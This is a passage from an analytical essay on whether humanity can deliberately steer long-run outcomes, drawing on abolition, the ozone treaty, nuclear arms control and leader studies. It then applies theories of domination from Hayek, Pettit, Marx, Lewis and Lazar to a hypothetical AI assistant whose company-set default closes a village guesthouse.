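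The trend that Kulveit describes may not continue, and we can't tell from past competition whether it will. Dafoe's position has a different weakness, because he gives no date by which competition must win. A society that has refused a technology for a century might be a counterexample, or it might still lose to its competitors later.

### Who controls it

Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. This argument is plausible about what companies will build, but it leaves open who will own the robots. If the robots save $10 million a year in wages, the money could go to a company's shareholders, to a cooperative of former cleaners, or to the public through a tax, and the rooms would be equally clean in each case.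 *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable and argues that people can still decide where and how fast to use it, and for whose benefit.

That may be too optimistic, because a technology can also influence who gains control. One technodeterminist reason to worry about AI, according to keller, is that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. Those citizens might no longer have the means to demand a share of the $10 million.

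Timing therefore affects who has control. Drago wants companies to build competitive AI that assists workers, and argues that the incentive to do so is strongest while ordinary people still have wages to spend. If enough of them lose their jobs, the market for such tools may shrink before the tools are good enough to compete. Who ends up owning the same machines could then depend on whether competitive tools or mass job losses came first. Drago has not shown that AI that assists workers will stay competitive for long, and keller expects a highly automated future whichever route is taken.

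### What would settle the disagreement

Drago complains that Mechanize's position is unfalsifiable. If people hold back a technology, a determinist can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that people will give in later. Mechanize's treatment of cloning comes close to this. But the claim could be tested if determinists said in advance which technologies offer a large and quick advantage, which have good substitutes, and how long they expect any country to hold out.

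| Question | How far the evidence goes | What would help to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| What people invent | Many basic technologies are likely to appear in any large, inventive population; details and minor ideas are much less certain | Comparing what isolated groups of researchers found, including what only one group found |
| When they invent it | Waits range from a couple of years to many centuries, and deliberate delays have worked for a while | Dating the prerequisites of inventions from a list that includes ones people could have made but didn't |
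| How they use it | Countries with the same knowledge use it very differently when there are substitutes or competition is weak | Seeing whether countries that refuse a technology with a large advantage give in by a date set beforehand |
| Who controls it | Evidence about inventions settles very little | Comparing places that adopt similar AI under different ownership and taxes, and checking whether the differences last |

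Clancy suggests a version of the first test that researchers could run now: take the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that never reached the West during the Cold War, and count how many had a Western counterpart. If nearly all did, the case for a fixed path would be much stronger, at least for mathematics. If only half did, even important discoveries would depend heavily on who was working on what.

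Predicting technology's path is harder. Asterisk describes a historical tree of more than 1,550 technologies, with over 1,700 links between them. The tree's creator doesn't think anyone can use it to predict the next big technology.

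## How far deliberate action has changed long-run outcomes

Even if people can't control which technologies appear, they may be able to change what societies do, including practices that long predate modern technology. Such a change is evidence of deliberate steering only if it would not have happened anyway. That is hard to check because nobody can rerun history without the people who tried to change it.

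### Why Britain gave up the slave trade

The end of the Atlantic slave trade is the strongest example of deliberate action changing long-run outcomes, while skeptics' strongest example is the spread of farming. In the 1790s, traders brought 771,000 enslaved people to the European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil, and British ships carried about half of all those transported. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the people whom British colonists still held as slaves.

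In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that slavery had helped finance Britain's industrial revolution, but that the sugar islands then declined and their protected markets hindered industrialists who wanted free trade. On this account, Britain gave up slavery when it stopped serving British capitalism, and moral arguments made much less difference than the abolitionists thought.

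Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, drawing on Drescher and others, reports that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806 and that their share was rising. It also reports that over the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. By 1850 Britain's share of world production was 15%. These figures make it hard to argue that Britain was abandoning an industry already in decline.

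*Britain Slavery and anti slavery* (2021), published by History Reclaimed, a website that often defends Britain's imperial past, quotes the historian David Brion Davis as saying that scholars have "wholly discredited" Williams's claim about how slavery financed industry. That goes too far, since economic historians have recently revived parts of the claim. But even if Williams was right about where some of the money for factories came from, he could still be wrong about why Britain ended the slave trade.

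According to Kaufmann and Pape, the core of the abolitionist movement consisted of Protestants outside the Church of England. The three largest of these groups made up only about 3.5% of English adults in 1807. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England, so they cared as much about reforming their own country as about Africans. The abolitionists succeeded partly through luck, because the main parties were often so evenly matched that they needed abolitionist support.

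Economic interest did affect the tactics abolitionists used to reach a goal they already had. Santin (2014), in *From Moral Condemnation to Economic Strategies*, notes that they campaigned for nearly twenty years before the full ban. In 1806 they won a partial ban by presenting it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in the war against Napoleon.

### What Britain paid

The British ban did not stop the trade, because slave traders sailed under other flags. They shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Britain bribed and threatened other governments and sent naval patrols to catch slave ships. These efforts led to a short war with Brazil and serious disputes with France and the United States. The trade ended in 1867, when Cuba enforced its own ban under British pressure. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mainly from disease.

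Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic cost at nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss, 1808–1867 | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
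| Business of carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 |
| **Total as stated** | **1.78** |

The lines add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total equals the line for West African exports, so the total may exclude that line to avoid counting the same goods twice.

Most of the estimate is lost business, which overstates the cost if merchants could move their ships and money into other trades. The historian David Eltis, cited by History Reclaimed, calculated that Britain spent almost as much suppressing the slave trade from 1816 to 1862 as it had earned in profits from the trade over an equally long period before the ban. If profits were that close to the cost of suppression, they were probably far below the 0.55% in the table. The true cost may therefore have been well under 1.78%.

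The cost was still high enough for people to notice. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Parliament later voted on whether to withdraw the naval patrols against the trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan analyzed these votes and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason members supported the patrols.

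### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. According to a review of the book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, he judges the long-run value of an outcome by multiplying how good it is on average, how long it lasts, and its "contingency", which depends on whether and when it would have come about anyway.

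How much the abolitionist campaign achieved depends on how long the Atlantic slave trade would have continued without it. Assuming a constant 52,500 people a year, the campaign spared about one million people if the trade would otherwise have lasted another 20 years, and more than five million if it would have lasted another 100. Either would be a huge achievement, but the abolitionists changed humanity's long-run direction only if slavery would otherwise have lasted much longer still.

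MacAskill doubts that industrialization would have made slavery obsolete. Enslaved people in ancient Greece worked as metalworkers, bankers and managers, so slaveholders could presumably have used them in a modern economy too. He also points out that abolition essentially happened once, in a wave that spread around the world. Farming, by contrast, began independently in about a dozen regions. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown makes a similar argument. People in many civilizations questioned slavery, and enslaved people periodically attacked it, but no lasting moral campaign arose until the British one in the 1700s.

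This evidence is weaker than it looks because once the British movement had spread, no other society had the chance to start one independently. There were also efforts against the slave trade elsewhere at about the same time. Colonial elites from Massachusetts to Virginia tried to restrict it after the Seven Years' War, and Denmark decided on a ban before Britain did, partly because its officials expected Britain and France to act soon. These efforts influenced one another, but they may also have had common causes that would have produced an antislavery movement somewhere.

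Most historians nevertheless accept something like MacAskill's conclusion. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says that almost all current scholarship on abolition at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. Critics object mostly to how he tells the story. *What We Owe the Past* calls his understanding of history "strangely naive". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes a passage that acknowledges the "countless acts of resistance" by enslaved people but sets them aside to focus on whether abolition was contingent.

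Resistance by enslaved people affects how much of abolition can be credited to campaigners in Britain. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and a large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade British politicians that slavery was too dangerous to keep. If revolts would eventually have made slavery too costly everywhere, abolition depended less on the campaigners. But enslaved people had rebelled for thousands of years without ending slavery as an institution.

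*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologizing the campaign. It treats the campaign as showing both the possibilities and the limits of such interventions, and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. Planters replaced many freed workers with indentured laborers from India. In 2022, the International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that nearly 28 million people had been in forced labor the year before. But no country now legally recognizes the ownership of people, and the Atlantic trade has never resumed. Deliberate action probably ended that trade at least decades early, but it is much less certain that it saved the world from permanent slavery.

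### Repairing the ozone layer

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The first version required rich countries to halve their production of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop. Every country has now ratified it.

Emissions of CFC-11, one of the most important of these chemicals, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 50,000 in 2019. The atmosphere recovers more slowly, because CFCs stay in it for decades. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier levels since around 2000. A 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the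 Arctic, and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stay the same.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was small, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes the greater loss to weather and says the long-term recovery is on track. A more serious concern is leaks from factories, which still use some ozone-depleting chemicals to make other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that such leaks and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

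Without the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer would probably have suffered much more damage. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated production of ozone-depleting chemicals growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Companies might have switched to other chemicals before then, but CFCs were cheap and worked well, so customers had little reason to stop buying them.

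The treaty was also unusually easy to agree on. American officials estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country joined. The United States would gain more if others joined, but it didn't need to trust them to do so, unlike a state in the arms race described earlier, which lost a point if it held back alone.

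Substitutes for CFCs also made the agreement easier. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, opposed regulation for years, then came to support international limits and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, but many of them were not ready for sale in 1987. Companies had little reason to finish developing them until governments restricted CFCs, so the agreement also helped to produce the substitutes.

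The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains that companies replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs, and this reduction should prevent 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11 emissions had risen when they should have been falling. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped again. The system worked because people could detect mistakes and cheating by measuring the air, and then respond.

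### The bomb that nobody gave up

Governments had tried something more ambitious in 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb fuel. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Once these controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

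The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterward, the reverse of the American plan. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while only the United States had bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up that advantage before they could check what the Soviets were building. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s, the world had roughly 70,000 nuclear weapons.

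Historians disagree about whether either government was sincere. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and he might not have accepted any plan that stopped it. If so, no deal would have been acceptable to both governments, and better inspection would not have saved the plan.

Governments later did better with the more modest aim of limiting how many countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably helped. The treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so they had little to lose by supporting it.

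### When leaders die in office

A single ruler might change a country's course more easily than the thousands of people involved in a treaty or campaign, but it is hard to tell whether the ruler caused a given change. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under the next leader may just be the end of a recession.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, and 105 of these leaders died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, which may reflect a country's troubles, and could use 57 of the other 77 deaths.

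For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Growth is always changing, so they tested whether it changed more than usual. The changes around deaths had a variance 1.312 times what chance would produce. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders picked at random, the typical effect of a leader is

σ × √((*J* − 1)/*T*) = 6.0 × √(0.312/5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

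Here σ is the usual variation in yearly growth, *J* is the variance ratio, and *T* is the number of years on each side. A leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about 84% of leaders) therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. After 20 years, that would make a country about a third richer than it would have been under an average leader.

The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and seemed strongest where rulers faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died in 1976.

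In *Leadership or luck?* (2021), Berry and Fowler reached almost the same estimate by another method. Using data from 1876 to 2010, they randomly shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained growth better than the real order did. They too found little evidence of an effect in democracies, and suggested that democracies may choose leaders of more similar quality. In the United States, they found no evidence that mayors affect local income or crime.

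Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, accept that leaders matter in general but show that it is hard to identify which ones do. Of 650 leaders, they could distinguish only about 45 from leaders with no effect on growth. Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that a ruler's contribution is hard to separate from luck.

Rulers also seem to have mattered in earlier centuries. *History's Masters*, by Ottinger and Voigtländer, studies 339 European monarchs who reigned between about 1000 and 1800. Royal families often married relatives without knowing that inbreeding could harm their children, which made some heirs less able more or less by accident. A monarch one standard deviation more able than average expanded the state's territory by about 16% and its urban population by 14%. Where parliaments constrained the monarch, ability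 made almost no difference.

These studies refute the idea that only impersonal forces matter, but they show little deliberate control over outcomes. They measure how much depends on who is in charge, which may be a matter of luck. Mao did not set out to make China grow slowly, and no one chose an inbred king in order to lose territory. If a country's future depends on a ruler's heart attack, it could easily have gone differently, even though nobody chose the outcome.

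### Small, rare or convenient

A skeptic can accept all this and still argue that deliberate successes don't show that humanity chose its direction, because they are too small, too rare and too convenient for the powerful. The ozone treaty was small in this sense, since it changed refrigerators and spray cans but left industrial society much as it was. Abolition is harder to call small, because slavery had been part of many societies for thousands of years.

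A better objection is that such successes are rare. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case of a state accepting such high costs for a moral cause abroad. Rich countries, by comparison, gave an average of 0.23% of national income in foreign aid without commercial conditions from 1975 to 1996. Many other ambitious efforts failed. In 1928 governments signed a pact renouncing war, and eleven years later they were fighting the Second World War. If 50 movements try to change the world and two succeed, a new movement has little reason to expect success, but it would still be wrong to claim that nobody has ever changed the world on purpose.

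The ozone treaty clearly served the countries that signed it. It still counts as deliberate change because the benefit would not have come without anyone aiming for it, since the market was not about to abandon CFCs. The abolition of slavery is harder to explain by self-interest, though Britain could pursue it partly because it was so rich and had the strongest navy.

It also matters whether a cost lowers income by a fixed share or slows growth. An economy that grows 2% a year and loses a steady 1.8% of its income is always less than a year behind where it would have been. If it instead grows 1.8 points more slowly than a rival, its size relative to the rival halves in about 39 years. Britain could keep up its campaign for sixty years because most of the cost did not compound. Restraint is much harder to sustain when it slows growth or leaves a country open to attack, as giving up the bomb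 might have done. The limits on AI that companies and governments discussed in 2026 could be hard to sustain for the same reasons.

Neither success required much foresight about details. Kaufmann and Pape report that abolitionists wrongly expected other countries to follow Britain quickly, free labor to produce sugar as cheaply as slave labor, and the end of the slave trade to improve the treatment of people still enslaved. The governments that restricted CFCs likewise encouraged replacements that warmed the planet. In both cases people knew what they wanted to stop, could see that it hadn't stopped, and tried again. This suggests that steering can work with less foresight than Assadi's standard might seem to require, if people can see their mistakes and still correct them.

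The evidence shows that people can end a single practice or family of products across much of the world and keep it from returning for several generations, but it does not show that they can set the general course of a civilization or hold back a weapon their rivals want. The oldest success considered here, the end of the Atlantic slave trade, has lasted about 160 years, less than 2% of the time since farming began.

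## Whether it matters that someone does the choosing

People have deliberately ended a few practices, but nobody chose most of the conditions they live under. An AI default is different, because a company usually chose it or at least could change it. Whether that makes the default worse, better or no different is a moral question that history can't settle.

Suppose a village guesthouse gets 1,000 bookings a year and needs 700 to stay open. In one case, 400 of its usual guests, each for their own reasons, start to prefer a chain hotel by the highway. In the other, those 400 guests find rooms through one company's AI assistant, and the company changes the default so that the assistant suggests the chain hotel. In both cases, the guesthouse is left with 600 bookings and closes, and the guests stay at the same hotel for the same price. Does anyone lose anything more when the company causes the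 switch?

### Hayek on coercion

Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), defines freedom as the absence of coercion by other people. To coerce someone is to threaten them with harm to make them do what you want. The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the options so that the least painful one serves the coercer's purpose. By this definition, a person can lack options and still be free, like a rock climber who can see only one way off a cliff. Hayek also considers a penniless vagabond freer than a well-fed conscript.

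By this definition, nobody coerced the owner if the guests' tastes changed. The guests ruined the business, but they weren't trying to make the owner do anything. Hayek says such harm affects a person's freedom no differently from a fire or a flood.

The company may not have coerced anyone either. If it changed the default because it thought travelers would like the chain hotel better, it wanted nothing from the owner. If it instead threatened to remove the listing unless the owner stopped criticizing it in the local newspaper, it would be trying to control what the owner does. That would be coercion if the owner couldn't do without the listing. Hayek compares a famous painter who charges a huge fee, and coerces nobody, with the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who can make the other settlers do anything. For Hayek, the service has to be crucial to someone's survival or to "the preservation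 of what I most value". The listing might not meet that condition for an owner who could easily find other work, but it might for one whose family has run the guesthouse for a century.

The guests may have a stronger complaint. Hayek holds that what he says about coercion applies equally to deception, because a deceiver also manipulates the facts people rely on. If the chain pays for the recommendation and the assistant presents it as the best match, the guests unknowingly serve the company's ends instead of their own. They get the same room as people who wanted the chain hotel, but the company has wronged them. So on Hayek's view, a chosen default can be worse than the same result from a market.

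Hayek also thinks buyers are independent of sellers partly because sellers rarely care what buyers do with their purchases. An electricity company, for example, may supply both a monastery and a casino. But AI companies train their assistants to consider why someone wants help. Refusing to help build a bioweapon is hardly tyranny, but users depend more on a company's beliefs as it judges more of their everyday purposes.

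He would require a coercive monopolist to treat all customers alike. An owner can plan around a published rule that ranks every lodging by price and reviews, but not around an order to drop one guesthouse. Equal treatment would not necessarily save the guesthouse, though, because a rule that ranked lodgings by their distance from the highway would treat them all alike and still put this one out of business.

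### Power that nobody uses

Hayek's test depends on what the company does and why, but the republican tradition in political philosophy, which Pettit helped revive, is concerned with what the company *could* do. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will".

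Pettit (2024) explains the idea with a doorkeeper in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. If every door in front of you is open but a doorkeeper can close any of them at will, you can go where you want only because the doorkeeper lets you. A slave with a kindly master is unfree for the same reason, even if the master never interferes.

Now suppose the company never touches the guesthouse's listing. The owner still gets 1,000 bookings a year but knows that the company could take away 400 of them with little effect on its own profits. When the newspaper asks for a comment about the company, the owner says something polite. Hayek would find no coercion here, since nobody has made a threat, but Pettit would find domination, because the company can heavily penalize the owner for speaking freely.

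They also disagree about the case where nobody at the company decided to drop the guesthouse and a quirk of training removed it. Hayek would treat this harm like the flood, because nobody intended it. For Pettit, the accident itself isn't domination, but the company dominates the owner if it can restore or withhold the listing as it pleases.

On this account, the skeptical reply is incomplete, because people who never had control can still lose the freedom of having no master. Nobody controls the weather now, but a company might learn to control it and deliver exactly the rain that would have fallen anyway. Farmers would have no less control than before, but they would now have a reason to keep the company happy. The skeptic can correctly answer that most people in history already had masters, but that doesn't show that adding another would be harmless.

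Hamilton argues that algorithms already dominate people in this way. Someone secretly shopping for an engagement ring, for example, may use a private browser window so that advertisements don't spoil the surprise. This case is mild because the private window solves the problem, but the shopper is already adjusting to a power they can't question.

Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's opposing argument that algorithms might reduce domination. They argue that an algorithm has no will of its own and replaces officials whose judgment varies with mood or hunger. If nobody could alter the assistant's ranking at will, the owner would have nobody to please. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm can pass on its creators' will, so they add that citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of it. The claim that algorithms lack wills is also weaker for AI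 agents that pursue goals over many steps than for a program that scores loan applications.

### What would remove the domination

Pettit thinks people can be free without abolishing power. Governments need power to protect people from each other, and he proposes three kinds of control to keep them from using it arbitrarily. The last column adapts these controls to the company.

| Kind of control | Over a government | Over the company |
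|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary: limits on what it may do | The rule of law, checks and balances, secure rights, and reasons that all sides accept as relevant | Public ranking rules, and a duty to justify changes by those rules |
| Contestatory: ways to challenge it | Courts, independent media, protest, and reliable public information | Appeals to an outside body, lawsuits by groups of owners, and access to ranking data |
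| Selectional: a say in who holds power | Elections, and open appointments to specialized posts | A regulator whom elected officials appoint, and rivals that users can switch to |

These controls might not keep the guesthouse in business. Pettit's test is whether people who lose from a decision can reasonably regard it as tough luck, rather than as the work of someone hostile or indifferent to them. An owner who lost an appeal under fair rules would have no reason to flatter the company.

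A right of appeal also has to be backed by a fine if the company behaves badly. If the chain offers the company money to remove the guesthouse, the fine has to be larger than the offer. As with the deposits that might enforce a treaty, it has to be larger still if regulators catch only some offenders.

Pincione (2010) argues in *The Constitution of Nondomination* that dispersed economic power prevents domination and that free entry into markets helps to disperse it, so many of the interventions Pettit favors would be unnecessary. If ten companies' assistants each supplied 40 of the guesthouse's 1,000 bookings, the guesthouse could lose seven of those companies and still have 720 bookings, so no single company could threaten to close it.

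Yet rival AI models often give similar answers. All ten assistants might independently start recommending the chain hotel, and the guesthouse would close even though none of the companies had power over it. Competition would have removed the domination but not the harm, leaving the owner in much the same position as if 400 guests had changed their minds.

### Marx on domination without a master

For Hayek and Pettit, the owner who loses guests to a change in taste is unlucky but not unfree. As the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads him, Karl Marx disagreed. In *Karl Marx Loved Freedom* (2021), an interview about his book *Marx's Inferno*, Roberts treats *Capital* as an argument for a world free of domination. In another interview, Truthout's *Dismantling Domination*, Roberts says that economic inequality mattered to Marx because it results from domination and leads to more of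 it, but that it was not his main concern.

On this reading, a market can dominate people even though nobody commands them. The owner's living depends on what thousands of strangers decide to buy, and the owner can't bargain with them all or ask them to justify themselves. To keep the guesthouse open, the owner may have to cut prices, work longer hours and dismiss the cleaner.

The people who give orders are under the same pressure. If the chain's manager pays cleaners more than rival hotels do, the chain may lose customers. In the interview that Socialist Viewpoint published, Roberts says that the market's impersonal domination "mediates and transforms" other kinds of domination. The manager still has power over the cleaners, but competition strongly influences how the manager uses it.

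Pettit denies that impersonal forces can dominate people on their own. He accepts that poverty or unfair bargaining arrangements can expose people to domination by others, as when a bankrupt owner has to work for someone who can fire them at will. But he thinks it implausible that people are unfree whenever they fail to take control of the forces that affect them. By that standard, people ought to regulate every unplanned change in their language, as the Académie française tries to do for French.

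The comparison with language shows that a lack of collective control is not enough to make people unfree. But people rarely lose their homes because a language changes, whereas people who depend on a market can't safely ignore it. Roberts's argument is therefore strongest where people have no way to live outside the market. Someone who wouldn't call such dependence "domination" can still agree that it is bad.

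If Marx, as Roberts reads him, is right, skeptics gain a moral argument. The owner already lived at the mercy of choices that nobody controlled, so being at the mercy of an AI company may be no worse. But that would not make either condition acceptable. A prisoner moved to an equally bad prison has lost no freedom but still has every reason to want to leave. Marx wanted people to bring their economic life under common control, so a skeptic who uses his argument can't treat it as a reason to leave things alone.

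The two conditions may not be equal either, because the owner now depends on the company as well as the market. The guesthouse still has to compete for guests, and it also has to please the company. The company may in turn claim that it can't refuse the chain's money because a rival would take it.

### Lewis on power over later generations

In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis asks who would hold humanity's power to choose its future. He calls humanity's power over nature "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". An airplane lets people fly only if its owners let them board, and people can use it to bomb others. Radio also makes its listeners targets of propaganda. Public ownership would change who holds such power, but in practice a government would still hold it over everyone else.

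Lewis thinks the same is true across time. A generation that could make its descendants whatever it pleased would leave them weaker, however good their machines were, because it would already have decided how they would use those machines. That one age would rule all the later ones, and a few hundred people would rule that age, so humanity's power would not grow steadily.

Suppose the company's assistant accompanies children from an early age and teaches them to love chain hotels. When they grow up, the guesthouse closes because nobody wants it. The company has deceived no one about a particular booking, and every guest is content. Pettit would not accept contentment as proof of freedom, since a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. But contented people are unlikely to appeal, so the controls that protect the owner might never be used.

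Parents and teachers have always influenced what children want, but Lewis argues that they were also bound by the morality they taught, like old birds teaching young birds to fly. His "Conditioners", by contrast, would regard all morality as something they could manufacture, so they would have no moral standard for deciding what to produce. They would act on whatever impulses they had, which would come from causes such as heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity would then be subject to a few people, and those people to nature. A skeptic could cite this as a case in which somebody chose the future but nobody really directed it.

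This last step is the weakest part of Lewis's argument. People can understand where their values came from and still hold them. Someone who knows that a strict grandmother made them honest doesn't have to stop caring about honesty. But Lewis's point about power doesn't depend on this step. Even conscientious people at an AI company would be choosing for others, most of whom never asked them to.

### Why a known chooser might be better

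A harm may be easier to put right when we know who chose it than when nobody did. The owner has nobody to complain to if 400 guests change their minds, but if a company changed a default, the owner can ask it for an explanation and a regulator can order it to restore the listing, perhaps the same afternoon. If the company keeps misusing its power, the public can take that power away.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, because people can appeal against market results too. The village could subsidize the guesthouse or buy it, but it would have to find the money, and it couldn't make 400 people like the place again.

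In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar sets out when a company's power of this kind could be legitimate. He uses "Algorithmic City" to mean the network of relationships that people conduct through search engines, social media, AI assistants and similar systems. These systems can watch what people do and change what they see in real time, which gives their operators a kind of governing power. Lazar argues that people should not simply eliminate this power, because it can be justified if it serves good ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to someone with the authority to use it.

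The third condition is the hardest for the company to meet. Its ranking might help travelers and follow fair rules, but nobody gave the company the authority to decide which villages keep their guesthouses. Satisfied customers have agreed to use an assistant, not to be governed by one, and the guesthouse owner may not be a customer at all.

Accountability also requires that people can find out how someone is using power over them. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarizes Lazar's argument that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. If the company can't tell why its assistant dropped the guesthouse, it can't explain the decision to the owner, even though the owner knows whom to blame.

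*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of governance assume the people in charge and the people under them have roughly comparable minds. Another surgeon can check a surgeon's reasoning, even though a patient can't. If an AI system were far more capable than any human reviewer, it might defend a bad decision with reasons that nobody could fault. The company would then rarely have to pay a fine, so the chain's money might be worth taking.

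Reviewers could use other AI systems to check the explanation, but they would then have to trust those systems. They could also judge the company by its results, such as whether lodgings that pay the company do better than similar ones that don't. This doesn't require understanding how the assistant thinks, but it works only for harms that people know how to measure.

The law could supply some of the limits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using law to help specify how AI systems should act. Unlike a company's own values, laws are public and bind the company as well as its users, which partly meets Lewis's demand for a standard common to rulers and ruled. But the law permits an assistant to recommend either hotel, so it doesn't settle what the default should be.

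National law also has limited reach. Hamilton points out that technology companies operate across borders and innovate faster than governments can regulate them. The guesthouse may be in a small country whose government the company can ignore. A larger regulator would have more influence, but the villagers might have no vote in choosing that regulator.

In the talk *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar says that the risks of powerful AI give people a reason to centralize authority, but that doing so could undermine the liberal democratic values they want to protect. A single large developer is easier to find and regulate than a thousand small ones, but it also has more power to abuse. Lazar's group is working on AI agents that would act as advocates for their users instead of serving a platform. If each traveler had such an agent, the guesthouse's fate would again depend on 400 separate judgments.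 But a company that could change all the agents at once would still have the doorkeeper's power over the outcome.

Even a well-regulated company can't answer to everyone its choices affect. A traveler born in 2150, for example, can't appeal a default that a company sets today. The most people can do now for that traveler is leave the default open to change and make sure that someone accountable to the traveler has the power to change it.
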